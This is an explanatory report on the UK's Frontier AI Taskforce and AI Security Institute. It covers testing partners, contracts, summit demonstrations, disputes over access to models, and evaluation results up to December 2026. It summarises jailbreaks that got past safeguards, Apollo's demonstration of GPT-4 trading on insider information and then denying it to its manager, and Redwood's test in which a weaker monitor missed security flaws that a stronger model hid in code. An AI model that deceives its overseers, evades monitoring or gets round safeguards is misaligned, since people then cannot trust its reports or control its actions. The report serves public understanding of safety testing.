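The UK government said beforehand that the summit would focus mainly on two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as a criminal using AI in a cyberattack or a biological attack. The other was loss of control, in which the people responsible for an advanced AI system cannot stop it from acting against their wishes. The Taskforce prepared demonstrations on both, as well as on harm to society, such as biased advice, and on the unpredictable way new models gain abilities.

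### The eleven partners

The Taskforce had only 14 technical researchers that October, so it looked for partners with skills it lacked. The AI Safety Institute (2024) later wrote that it had started by testing for serious and plausible risks where it had expertise or could find a partner with it.

| Partner | Announced | Work for the Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | September 2023 | Models' ability to act on their own |
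| Redwood Research | September 2023 | Support for the same work |
| RAND | September 2023 | Support for the same work |
| Trail of Bits | September 2023 | Models' usefulness in cyberattacks |
| Collective Intelligence Project | September 2023 | Tests of social effects, through two people on secondment |
| Center for AI Safety | September 2023 | Links with other scientists |
| Advai | October 2023 | Weaknesses in frontier systems |
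| Faculty | October 2023 | Help that models could give to novices who want to do harm |
| Gryphon Scientific | October 2023 | Models' potential to speed up the life sciences |
| Apollo Research | October 2023 | Loss of control, including deception |
| OpenMined | October 2023 | Shared technical systems for safety research |

ARC Evals had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for what it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". A model with this ability could get money or computing power, make copies of itself and cope with unfamiliar problems. The field was very new, and ARC Evals described its first public report on such tests as a pilot study.

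The three partners announced in early October brought more specialised knowledge. Gryphon Scientific was a consultancy with experience in public health and biodefence. Faculty had helped the NHS build an early warning system for Covid-19 and the Home Office detect Islamic State propaganda, according to a government announcement republished by Dean (2023) in *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks*. Advai, a smaller British company, looked for flaws in AI systems.

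Most of the 11 organisations were testing models, but the Center for AI Safety's job was to connect the Taskforce with other researchers, and OpenMined's was to build systems that researchers could share.

### What the Taskforce bought

The Taskforce paid for some of this help. Trail of Bits started work on 24 July, six weeks after Hogarth's term began, under a contract listed on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of public contracts.

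| Supplier | Contract dates in 2023 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 24 July to 21 August | £164,700 |
| Trail of Bits | 4 to 18 September | £88,000 |
| Faculty | 5 September to 3 November | £487,325 |
| Trail of Bits | 18 September to 30 October | £406,100 |
| Gryphon Scientific | Listed on 18 October | £52,776 |

These five contracts total about £1.2 million, just over 1 per cent of the £100 million that ministers had announced. The Taskforce may have had others. Consolidate's *Trail of Bits, Inc*, a page that collects public spending records, identifies the supplier of the £88,000 contract. Consolidate's *Gryphon Scientific* gives the value of Gryphon's contract.

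DSIT awarded the two largest contracts without competition. It received one tender for each and said both times that only the chosen supplier could provide the services "owing to technical reasons". In the official notice of the Faculty award, Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services*, DSIT referred to a "unique capability" but did not explain it. Few firms had tested frontier models by then, and a competition might have taken much of the time left before the summit. But other British companies could not tell from the notice why they had been unable to bid.

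The Faculty contract was also sensitive because Hogarth owned shares in the company when he became chair. It is unclear whether he had sold them by 5 September, but he was paid their June price, so the contract could not have increased the amount.

Hiring contractors let the Taskforce start quickly, but contractors take their knowledge with them when the work ends. Trail of Bits' last contract in the table ended two days before the summit, and Faculty's ended the day after the summit closed. DSIT linked to the summit's web page in Faculty's Contracts Finder entry, so it evidently bought some of this work with the summit in mind. Gryphon won a larger contract, worth £392,487, the following January.

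### Computing power

The Taskforce needed little computing power to send questions to a chatbot, because the chatbot ran on the company's computers. It needed much more to fine-tune a model, or train it further for a particular purpose, and to study a model's inner workings. In September, the Taskforce said it was working with No10 Data Science, the data team at Downing Street, to get computing power for both.

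Isambard-AI, the supercomputer planned for Bristol, came too late for the summit. Its first phase was ready in summer 2024 and was first opened to a small group of users, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*. It had 168 of Nvidia's specialised chips, and the university expected another 5,280 to make it 32 times as powerful. The full £225 million machine opened on 17 July 2025, more than 20 months after the summit (University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol*). Ministers promised the institute priority access, but it is unclear when the institute first used the machine.

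### Tests of misuse

On the first day of the summit, the Taskforce gave a series of ten-minute demonstrations. The fullest public account is a summary that the AI Safety Institute published three months later. It covers both the demonstrations and research from before the summit, and it is hard to tell exactly what delegates saw on misuse.

Specialists at Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into stages and each stage into small tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or copying data out of a network without permission. They then scored a language model's performance on each task against an expert's. They concluded that models already in use might help a novice with a limited number of tasks, or speed up the novice's work on them.

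The scores depended on the specialists' judgement, and nobody measured what novices could do without a model. Researchers could find out how much a model helps by giving two groups of novices the same task and letting only one group use the model. If 30 per cent succeeded with it and 25 per cent without it, the model would have made only a small difference, however expert its answers looked.

The researchers compared language models with web search. In many cases the two gave broadly the same information, though the models were sometimes faster. The models had an advantage in some cases where the user needed coaching or help working out what had gone wrong. But they also made frequent mistakes, which could leave a novice worse off.

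The Taskforce and Faculty tried to jailbreak models. Simply rewording a request got past the safeguards immediately and produced help with a task that had both harmless and harmful uses. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, and people with fairly little skill could have used them. Sometimes a harmful request did not trigger the safeguards at all.

The Taskforce's staff tested models on 101 microbiology questions. Models released in 2021 got about 5 per cent right, and by 2023 accuracy had reached 60 per cent. This was good evidence of rapid progress, but answering questions is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, where a small practical mistake can ruin an experiment.

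### Tests of bias

The team began its work on social harm by repeating a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, who had found that image generators reproduce stereotypes. It used the same prompts on a wider range of newer models and took the first 12 images from each. The newer models produced better pictures but were still biased. In some cases, a request for "a poor white person" still produced mostly people who were not white.

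The team also designed a new test of career advice. The team invented teenagers with different interests and personalities, then changed only their sex or their parents' jobs. The model played a friend and recommended a career to each teenager. When told that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, one model suggested becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time and a historian 4 per cent. With less affluent parents, it suggested diplomat 13 per cent of the time and historian 74 per cent.

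This test came closer to measuring a real harm than many earlier bias tests, because the advice could affect what someone earned. But the AI Safety Institute published detailed figures for only this example and did not name the model, so readers cannot tell whether the gap was typical or unusually large.

### Tests of control

Three partners provided the demonstrations on loss of control. ARC Evals, later renamed METR, showed an AI agent, a model that can carry out a series of actions using tools such as a web browser. Researchers told the agent to steal a volunteer student's login details and gave it no other instructions. It made a plan, found accurate information about the student and drafted a convincing email. But it could not finish setting up an email account to send it from or building a fake university website.

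Apollo Research's demonstration attracted press attention. Apollo set up GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading public model, as a share trader at an imaginary company. In messages to the model, simulated colleagues warned that the company was in trouble, and one passed on a secret tip about a merger. The model had been told that trading on such information was illegal. It bought the shares about 70 per cent of the time, and it often denied having inside information when its manager asked.

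Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes this behaviour as consistent, and the researchers saw it repeatedly in this setting. But Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said in the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* that they had to look for a situation that produced it. He called the deception "more of an accident" than a plan to mislead people. The demonstration showed that a widely available model could deceive its user without being told to, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use.

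Redwood Research tested whether a weaker AI model could supervise a stronger one. The stronger model wrote code and hid security flaws in it, and the weaker model had to find them. It missed them about half the time.

Little is public about the session on unpredictable progress. For the other subjects, Apollo, METR and Redwood published technical reports, but the AI Safety Institute gave only short summaries of its own tests and of the work with Trail of Bits and Faculty. Its staff also wrote that the demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience what current models could do and what might come next, not "to present robust evaluations research".

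### What the summit agreed on testing

On 2 November, leaders from ten countries and the European Union met the main AI companies. China had signed the broader Bletchley Declaration on AI's risks the day before, but did not take part in this session. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on the session, those present recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models before and after release.

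In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak called the safety testing plan "a historic agreement" and said that until then only the companies had tested new models. That was not quite right, given ARC Evals' earlier testing.

The agreement was also looser than he described. It specified no tests, deadlines or penalties. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders tested models developed in their own countries, but this gave Britain no clear right to test most leading models, which came from the United States. Companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models but did not settle how much access testers would get.

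Hogarth later said the companies agreed to testing, and Sunak decided to turn the Taskforce into a lasting institute, because of the demonstrations and a government paper on AI risks that included previously classified information. The demonstrations may have helped persuade the companies, although three of them had already promised access in June. But Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, six days before the summit, so the versions delegates saw can hardly explain his decision. He may have seen earlier results.

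### The new institute

The AI Safety Institute, launched on 2 November, had three main functions:

- to develop and run tests of advanced AI systems
- to carry out research on making AI safer
- to exchange information with governments, companies, researchers and the public

In the institute's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology repeated the argument that testers should be independent of the companies, and added that national security tests required secret knowledge that only governments had.

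The research was partly meant to improve the tests. For instance, the institute would look for ways to keep testers from underestimating a model because they had not found the best way to use it. It would also study safety methods that companies had neglected. It could pass safety information between companies when competition law or commercial secrecy might stop them from sharing it directly.

The institute was not a regulator and would not certify any model as safe, and companies would still decide what to release. The government promised to keep the institute's annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. The United States announced its own institute at about the same time, and CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counted both among the summit's major tangible outcomes.

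### How much was ready?

The Taskforce had working tests for bias and microbiology that its own staff could run. With contractors, it could also test models' cyber skills and try to break their safeguards. The Taskforce had made real progress in less than five months, but it depended almost entirely on its partners' experiments to test autonomous agents.

Testing before release was still a plan. On 30 October the Frontier AI Taskforce was working with the companies to secure the access they had promised. Under the statement on testing, the institute's "first milestone" was to build an evaluations process in time for the next generation of models.

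By early February 2024, the institute had begun part of the plan, testing companies' models before release, according to Hogarth. But it still lacked the capacity to test every released model, and its staff said they wanted to carefully study how much AI helps attackers.

### Criticism of the summit

Before the summit, critics such as The Citizens had complained that it would neglect the harm AI was already doing. Some delegates agreed. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants suggested that wider social risks might themselves be an urgent threat to democracy, human rights and equality, and many wanted governments to deal with current and future risks at the same time.

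The organisers replied that working on frontier risks did not prevent anyone from tackling existing ones. They pointed to other international work on existing harms, including the Council of Europe's negotiations on an AI treaty. The Taskforce had also put bias on the programme, which weakens the claim that the summit ignored present harms. But the Taskforce had limited money and staff. The five contracts above were all for work on misuse or biology, and it left social harm to its own staff and the two people on secondment.

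The other main complaint was that the companies' commitments were voluntary. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the government's own press release that such commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Several participants thought the commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Some suggested that governments should treat powerful models as dangerous until developers proved them safe, or start testing them early in training. The participants left these proposals for later meetings.

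The British government answered that it first had to understand the risks, and that the institute's work would then inform regulation. A week after the summit, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers promised to set out their next steps on regulation by the end of the year. There was a good case for learning how to test models before writing detailed rules about them. But ministers could have required companies to provide access to their models while letting the institute choose the tests, and the summit's statement did not commit them to do so.

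## Do companies have to let the institute test their models?

No, British law does not require AI companies to let the institute test their models, before or after release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on the goodwill of the leading developers, and that only legislation could change that. Companies gave it patchy access in early 2024 and much better access from that summer. In September 2026 the arrangement broke down for several weeks because the American government asked companies to hold new models back.

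### What the companies promised

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made the first promise in June 2023, when Sunak announced that they would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. Early access suggests a model that the public cannot use yet, but the word "or" meant that a company could instead give priority access by moving government researchers to the front of the queue for a model it had already released. Sunak did not say how long testers would have with each model or what they could do with it.

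The Bletchley statement that November was clearer about timing, covering testing both before and after release. Meta and several other companies also took part in the session, so the understanding now extended beyond the original three. But it still left each company to decide how much to hand over. The government had been just as lenient about the companies' own safety policies. In *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published a few days before the summit, the UK Government "encouraged" companies to publish the details of those policies.

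### What counts as access

Access can mean several things, and a test is only as good as the access behind it.

| What the company provides | What testers can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | Question the model as a customer would | Safeguards may hide what the model can do |
| A version with safeguards removed | Measure the abilities underneath | The company has to prepare it and trust the testers |
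| Internal documents | Check how the company trained and tested the model | They cover only what the company wrote down |
| The model's weights | Run, retrain and study the model on their own computers | Anyone who stole a copy could use the model |

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves. Companies that sell access to their models guard the weights closely. Other developers publish theirs, so anyone can download and run these "open-weight" models.

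Suppose a tester asks a model how to make a virus more infectious, and it refuses. Through the public interface, the tester can't easily tell whether the model has the knowledge, but could find out much faster with a version without safeguards. If the model does have it, someone may eventually find a jailbreak that gets it out.

Once a model is on general sale, the institute can sign up like any other customer, but so can criminals. Pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a model before its release, gives the company time to fix what the testers find. However, the company may keep changing the model after the tests, so the version people use may behave differently from the one the institute tested.

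A company can therefore truthfully say it has given the institute access, even if the institute still lacks the access it needs. This helps explain why outsiders found the first public dispute hard to judge.

### The dispute of 2024

In February 2024, about three months after the summit, the Financial Times reported that companies were pressing the institute to explain its tests, including how long they would take and what would happen to the results. The government replied that testing was already under way and that it expected developers to deal with any risks before launching a model. Hogarth's progress report that month also said the institute had begun testing models before their release.

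But Politico reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the institute access to new models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close, by allowing tests of its Gemini models before their full release. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", though his company was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to go through separate procedures in every country.

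These accounts could both be true. If the institute had tested only Google DeepMind's models early, Hogarth could fairly say that testing had begun, and Politico that most of the leading companies had not cooperated. The institute's first test results, published in May, did not help outsiders work this out because they identified the models by colours instead of names.

Later that month, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the matter in a report on how Britain governed AI, their last before the general election. They announced it in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee found the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused, and said a refusal would break the agreement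 made at the summit.

That was a strong reading of a vague agreement. The companies had accepted the principle of outside testing before release, so refusing outright would have been hard to defend. But a company that said it was still working out the details, as Anthropic did, had not clearly broken the agreement. Naming companies would have put pressure on them, but it might also have made them warier of an institute whose requests they were free to refuse.

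### The first published tests

Anthropic soon changed its position. When it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that the British institute had tested the model beforehand and shared its results with the American institute.

The two institutes published their first joint report on such a test in November 2024, on an upgraded version of the same model, and a second in December, on OpenAI's o1. The American institute had signed agreements with both companies that August, which probably made the joint work easier. Joint testing also partly addressed Clegg's complaint, since a company could deal with two governments at once.

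The report on Anthropic's upgraded model came out about four weeks after the model's release, and the report on OpenAI's o1 came out about two weeks after its release. The companies could make changes before launch based on the testers' private feedback, but the public could not use the reports to judge beforehand whether a launch was wise.

### Agreements with the companies

In 2025 the government put its relations with the leading developers in writing, signing memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. Such memoranda set out what both sides intend to do, and neither side can normally enforce them in court.

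The agreements covered much more than testing. In March 2026 an MP asked whether they contained "specific, measurable deliverables". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, listed none but gave examples of work already under way, including an assistant that Anthropic was building for the government's website and OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice. On testing, he said that before releasing their models, OpenAI and Anthropic had each dealt with dozens of weaknesses found with the institute's help.

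This is the best evidence that voluntary access worked. Companies gave the institute access early enough to change their products, and they acted on what it found. They also had their own reasons to cooperate, since the institute employed people who were unusually good at breaking safeguards and offered their help before criminals could try the same thing.

But the agreements tied a company's safety testing to its commercial hopes in Britain. The government wanted Anthropic to build a public service and to let officials test its models. If Anthropic had built the service but not allowed the tests, the government would have found it awkward to criticise the company.

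### The American restriction of June 2026

The first interruption of 2026 came in June, when the American government restricted access to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In the House of Lords on 16 June, one peer said President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make the models unavailable to anyone who was not an American citizen. Another said American companies had also lost access, and the British minister agreed that the models were unavailable worldwide.

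Both peers may have been right. Bloomberg later reported that the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company that could not quickly check every customer's nationality might have had to switch the models off for everyone.

The restriction came too late to stop the institute's pre-release tests. The minister told the Lords that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release. Nobody in the debate said whether the institute could still use the models. An order covering foreign nationals would have applied to most of its staff unless they had an exemption.

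Without access at that point, testers could not have gone back to the model to check that any repair had worked. One peer asked whether Anthropic was fixing the jailbreak that had caused the alarm. The minister described the institute's good relations with developers but did not answer the question.

By July the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The institute, which had spent three years earning the companies' trust, now also needed the White House's consent.

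### The White House request of September 2026

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. The company said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to expand access. The institute was not American, so it could not test the model as a customer either. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have access.

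Politico explained why on 24 September. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg on 25 September. Andy Burnham, the British Prime Minister, had met Trump in New York two days before it appeared.

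The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. This is a reasonable aim if a model can find software weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. An official also told Politico, more bluntly, that "they’re American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not stopped the institute from testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release.

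It is less certain which other models the request affected. On 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took Politico's report to mean that the companies had held these models back from the institute. Neither company confirmed this. If Kelly's reading is right, Opus 5.5 would be the second Anthropic model the institute had missed in a month.

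The White House then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. The institute probably went without early access for longer, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before Politico published anything. The reversal only allowed companies to share their models, and they could still refuse, as they could in 2023.

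Even a few weeks without access is a long time for a testing body, because if a company releases a model during that period, the institute loses its chance to find weaknesses before the release.

### The case for a legal power

Two days after the Telegraph's story, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began an inquiry into AI safety. At the first hearing, it questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, partly about how they worked with the institute, according to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had just told MPs about the safety concerns that led them to leave.

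The committee published its conclusions on 18 November. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs praised the institute's work as "invaluable" but identified ten gaps in the British system. The second was the lack of any statutory power to gain access to models. The committee argued that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee three things:

- access to new models before release
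- disclosure of incidents
- action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe

The committee's underlying argument was that a government answerable to Parliament should decide which risks society should accept. Under the voluntary system, a company can decide whether its model is safe enough and whether anybody else checks.

Recent events had made the argument more pressing. In September, Narayan (2026) had told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* about several incidents that summer, at OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself, in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended.

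A right to test a model is much weaker than a right to stop its release, and the committee treated the lack of each as a separate gap. One peer had already told the Lords that the institute found ways round the safeguards on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch, and that Anthropic released them anyway. A power to demand access would not have changed that, since the institute already had access. The peer wanted the institute to be able to delay or prevent the launch of a dangerous model.

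Supporters of legislation also disagree about who should hold such powers. The campaign group ControlAI would turn the institute into an independent regulator that could set and enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* is more cautious. It says frontier AI may eventually need a new regulator, but describes a debate about whether to create one soon or wait for the science to mature, perhaps giving ministers interim powers.

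### The case against

The biggest difficulty is that most leading developers are abroad. The committee itself wrote that firms based in the United States and China make most of the most advanced models and are beyond Britain's legal reach. Parliament could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but a company might respond by not selling it there.

If a law required developers to give the institute three weeks with each new model before selling it in Britain, a company could hand the model over three weeks before its worldwide launch, as supporters would hope. It could also launch on time everywhere else and release the model in Britain later. British firms would then have to defend their networks without a model that attackers overseas might already be using.

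How likely a company is to give up the British market rather than allow a test depends on how much that market is worth to it and how much trouble the test would cause. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. The EU is a far larger market, though, so its experience is only a rough guide to what would happen in Britain.

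Testing also depends on companies' goodwill. A law can make a company hand over a model, but it is harder to make its engineers explain how the model works, prepare a version without safeguards or answer testers' questions quickly. A company that saw the institute as an inspector might do only what the law required. In the Lords debate, the minister said the institute had early access because developers respected it.

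This argument is persuasive about the quality of access, but less so about whether a company should be able to refuse altogether. Many banks and drug companies talk candidly to their inspectors even though the inspectors have legal powers. The institute could also go on working informally with willing companies and reserve legal powers for those that refuse.

Opponents can also argue that legislation is too slow. The institute can change its tests as soon as a new danger appears, while Parliament may take a year or more to pass a law and longer to amend it. A badly drafted law might commit the institute to tests that are out of date before they begin. Parliament could reduce this risk by requiring companies to give the institute access to their models and letting it decide how to test them.

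None of this would have solved the problem in September 2026, when the White House was asking Anthropic not to hand over Mythos 5.1. Even if a British law had ordered Anthropic to do so, it is an American company and would almost certainly have done what the White House asked. A legal power would have been more useful in 2024, when companies were hesitating for their own reasons.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead conclude from the interruption that the institute should depend less on early access and do more work that needs nobody's permission. It could, for example, help British testing firms grow or study how to verify what AI agents have done. That would make the institute's position more secure, but ministers would not learn from this work what an unreleased model can do.

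### The government's position in December 2026

For several years, ministers have avoided committing to a legal power, although Labour came to office promising an AI bill. When asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, Feryal Clark (2025) answered in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd (2025) said much the same in October, in another answer titled *AI Security Institute*. Neither answer dealt with unreleased models.

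The government's language became looser in 2026. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Politico's story about the White House appeared the next day.

On 30 November Burnham went further, telling a committee of senior MPs that independent experts should be able to check whether developers were managing risks properly, and that these experts might work inside the companies, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He offered this as one of four principles to start an international conversation, but did not promise a British law to enforce it.

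The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, added to the pressure in a speech in Doha on 5 December. She called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release, just as aircraft makers and drug companies must have their products checked. She warned that "released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*).

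The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British testing law the next day. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he told the BBC that Britain could lose access to models built overseas, including those it needed to defend itself, if it legislated alone. He said an AI law was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026). His warning applies most clearly to a law that tried to slow AI development. A law requiring companies to let the institute test a model for a few weeks would burden them much less, and might be less likely to drive them away.

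The government wants an international agreement instead. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to propose a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which would cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before the international talks finish.

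## What has the testing found, and how far can it be trusted?

Since 2023 the institute has found frontier models improving quickly in every field it tests, with the most striking results in hacking. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed a software task that would take an expert an hour. In November 2026 one model broke into a well-secured simulated company network in all 12 attempts, without human help. These results are good evidence of what a model can do in a test, but weaker evidence of how much damage it would do in the real world. The public can check very few of the results.

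### How an evaluation works

The institute wrote its own software for testing models, called Inspect, and made it freely available in April 2024, according to AISI's blog. A test in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a way of scoring what the model does.

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can exploit a security flaw. They build a small program with a flaw in it and hide a short piece of text that only someone who exploits the flaw can read. The testing software, Inspect, gives the model instructions and access to a sealed-off computer, then passes commands and results back and forth until the model submits an answer or reaches its usage limit. Inspect then checks the answer against the hidden text. The institute usually repeats each task ten times, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A model that finds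 the text in four of the ten attempts scores 40 per cent on that task.

Many tasks have no single right answer. When a model writes instructions for a laboratory experiment, for example, other AI models mark them from 1 to 10, and a mark below 5 means at least one essential part is missing. The institute checked some of these marks by having the instructions tried in a real laboratory.

Testers also need to know how well people do. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared models with people who had doctorates or similar experience, using more than 280 open-ended questions in each of two subjects. The experts scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. By 2025 the best model's biology score was 60 per cent higher than the experts', which works out at about 61 per cent.

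The institute grades hacking and software tasks by the experience they require or the time an expert would need. The times are experts' estimates, so a task rated at one hour might take a programmer 40 minutes or two hours.

Other organisations use Inspect too. METR moved to it from a platform of its own, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, runs standard tests on it. In November 2024 the institute also published dozens of ready-made tests. Sharing these tools makes the institute's methods easier to trust, because another team can run the same test on the same model and compare the results. But the institute keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat the tests that matter most to national security.

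### The results up to 2025

When the institute published its first results in May 2024, several models already showed about as much knowledge of chemistry and biology as people with doctorates. They could solve hacking exercises meant for secondary-school pupils but struggled with university-level ones. Basic jailbreaks worked on all of them.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on two years of tests of more than 30 systems.

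| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks for someone with under a year's experience | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified tasks that a model would need to do to copy itself | 5% (2023) | 60% (2025) |
| Biology questions, compared with the experts' score | 40% lower (2022) | 60% higher (2025) |

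In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete hacking tasks requiring more than ten years' experience. It estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026 AISI reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

During the Taskforce's early work, nobody had measured what novices could do without a model. The institute later filled this gap with a study that asked people without a scientific background to write instructions for an experiment with a virus. Some used a frontier model and the others had only the internet. The odds of writing workable instructions were 4.7 times as high for the people with a model (likely range 2.8 to 7.9). If 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, about 34 per cent of the model group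 would have. That is a large effect, but the study tested written instructions, not laboratory work.

The findings on safeguards were mixed. The institute compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain harmful requests, an expert needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the better-protected one. But the testers found weaknesses in every system they tried, and some companies protected their models much better than others. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated method that could produce jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

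### The cyber ranges of 2026

A cyber range is a simulated network that testers can attack safely. It is a harder test than a single exercise because the model has to link many steps, from getting into the network to reaching protected data.

A full attack takes 32 steps in The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. On a fixed budget, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done.

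The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The institute worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The testers had planted weaknesses in earlier ranges for models to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy and followed many of the defensive practices that experts recommend to real companies.

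On 1 December 2026 the institute published its first results from the range, for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested ideas, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

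Several conditions made the attack easier. AISI stressed in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it had tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the testers intended, and it is hard to tell how much this helped.

The range had no active defenders either. Security staff at a real company might notice a 15-hour attack and cut off the intruder's access. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argued that tests of hacking ability should include such defenders, and warned that models might soon beat most ranges made up of passive, vulnerable systems.

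Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Irregular's targets may have been better defended than Zero Energy, or it may have given the model less time. Either way, a model that can break into one carefully secured network can't necessarily break into all of them.

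The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. To reach that level, a model must either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is better evidence of the second ability than of the first, because it is one simulated network and the first requires many real systems.

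The NCSC responded to the results by warning, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC had helped to shape the test and could turn the result into public advice on the day it came out, which is one of the clearest benefits of having the testers inside government.

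OpenAI can keep safeguards on the Astra models, but a developer that releases an open-weight model loses that control. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart tested how well one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could hack. Kimi K3 fell well short of the leading American models. TechInformed reported that in a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws. But its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In another study that month, AISI found that recent open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking.

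### What companies did with the findings

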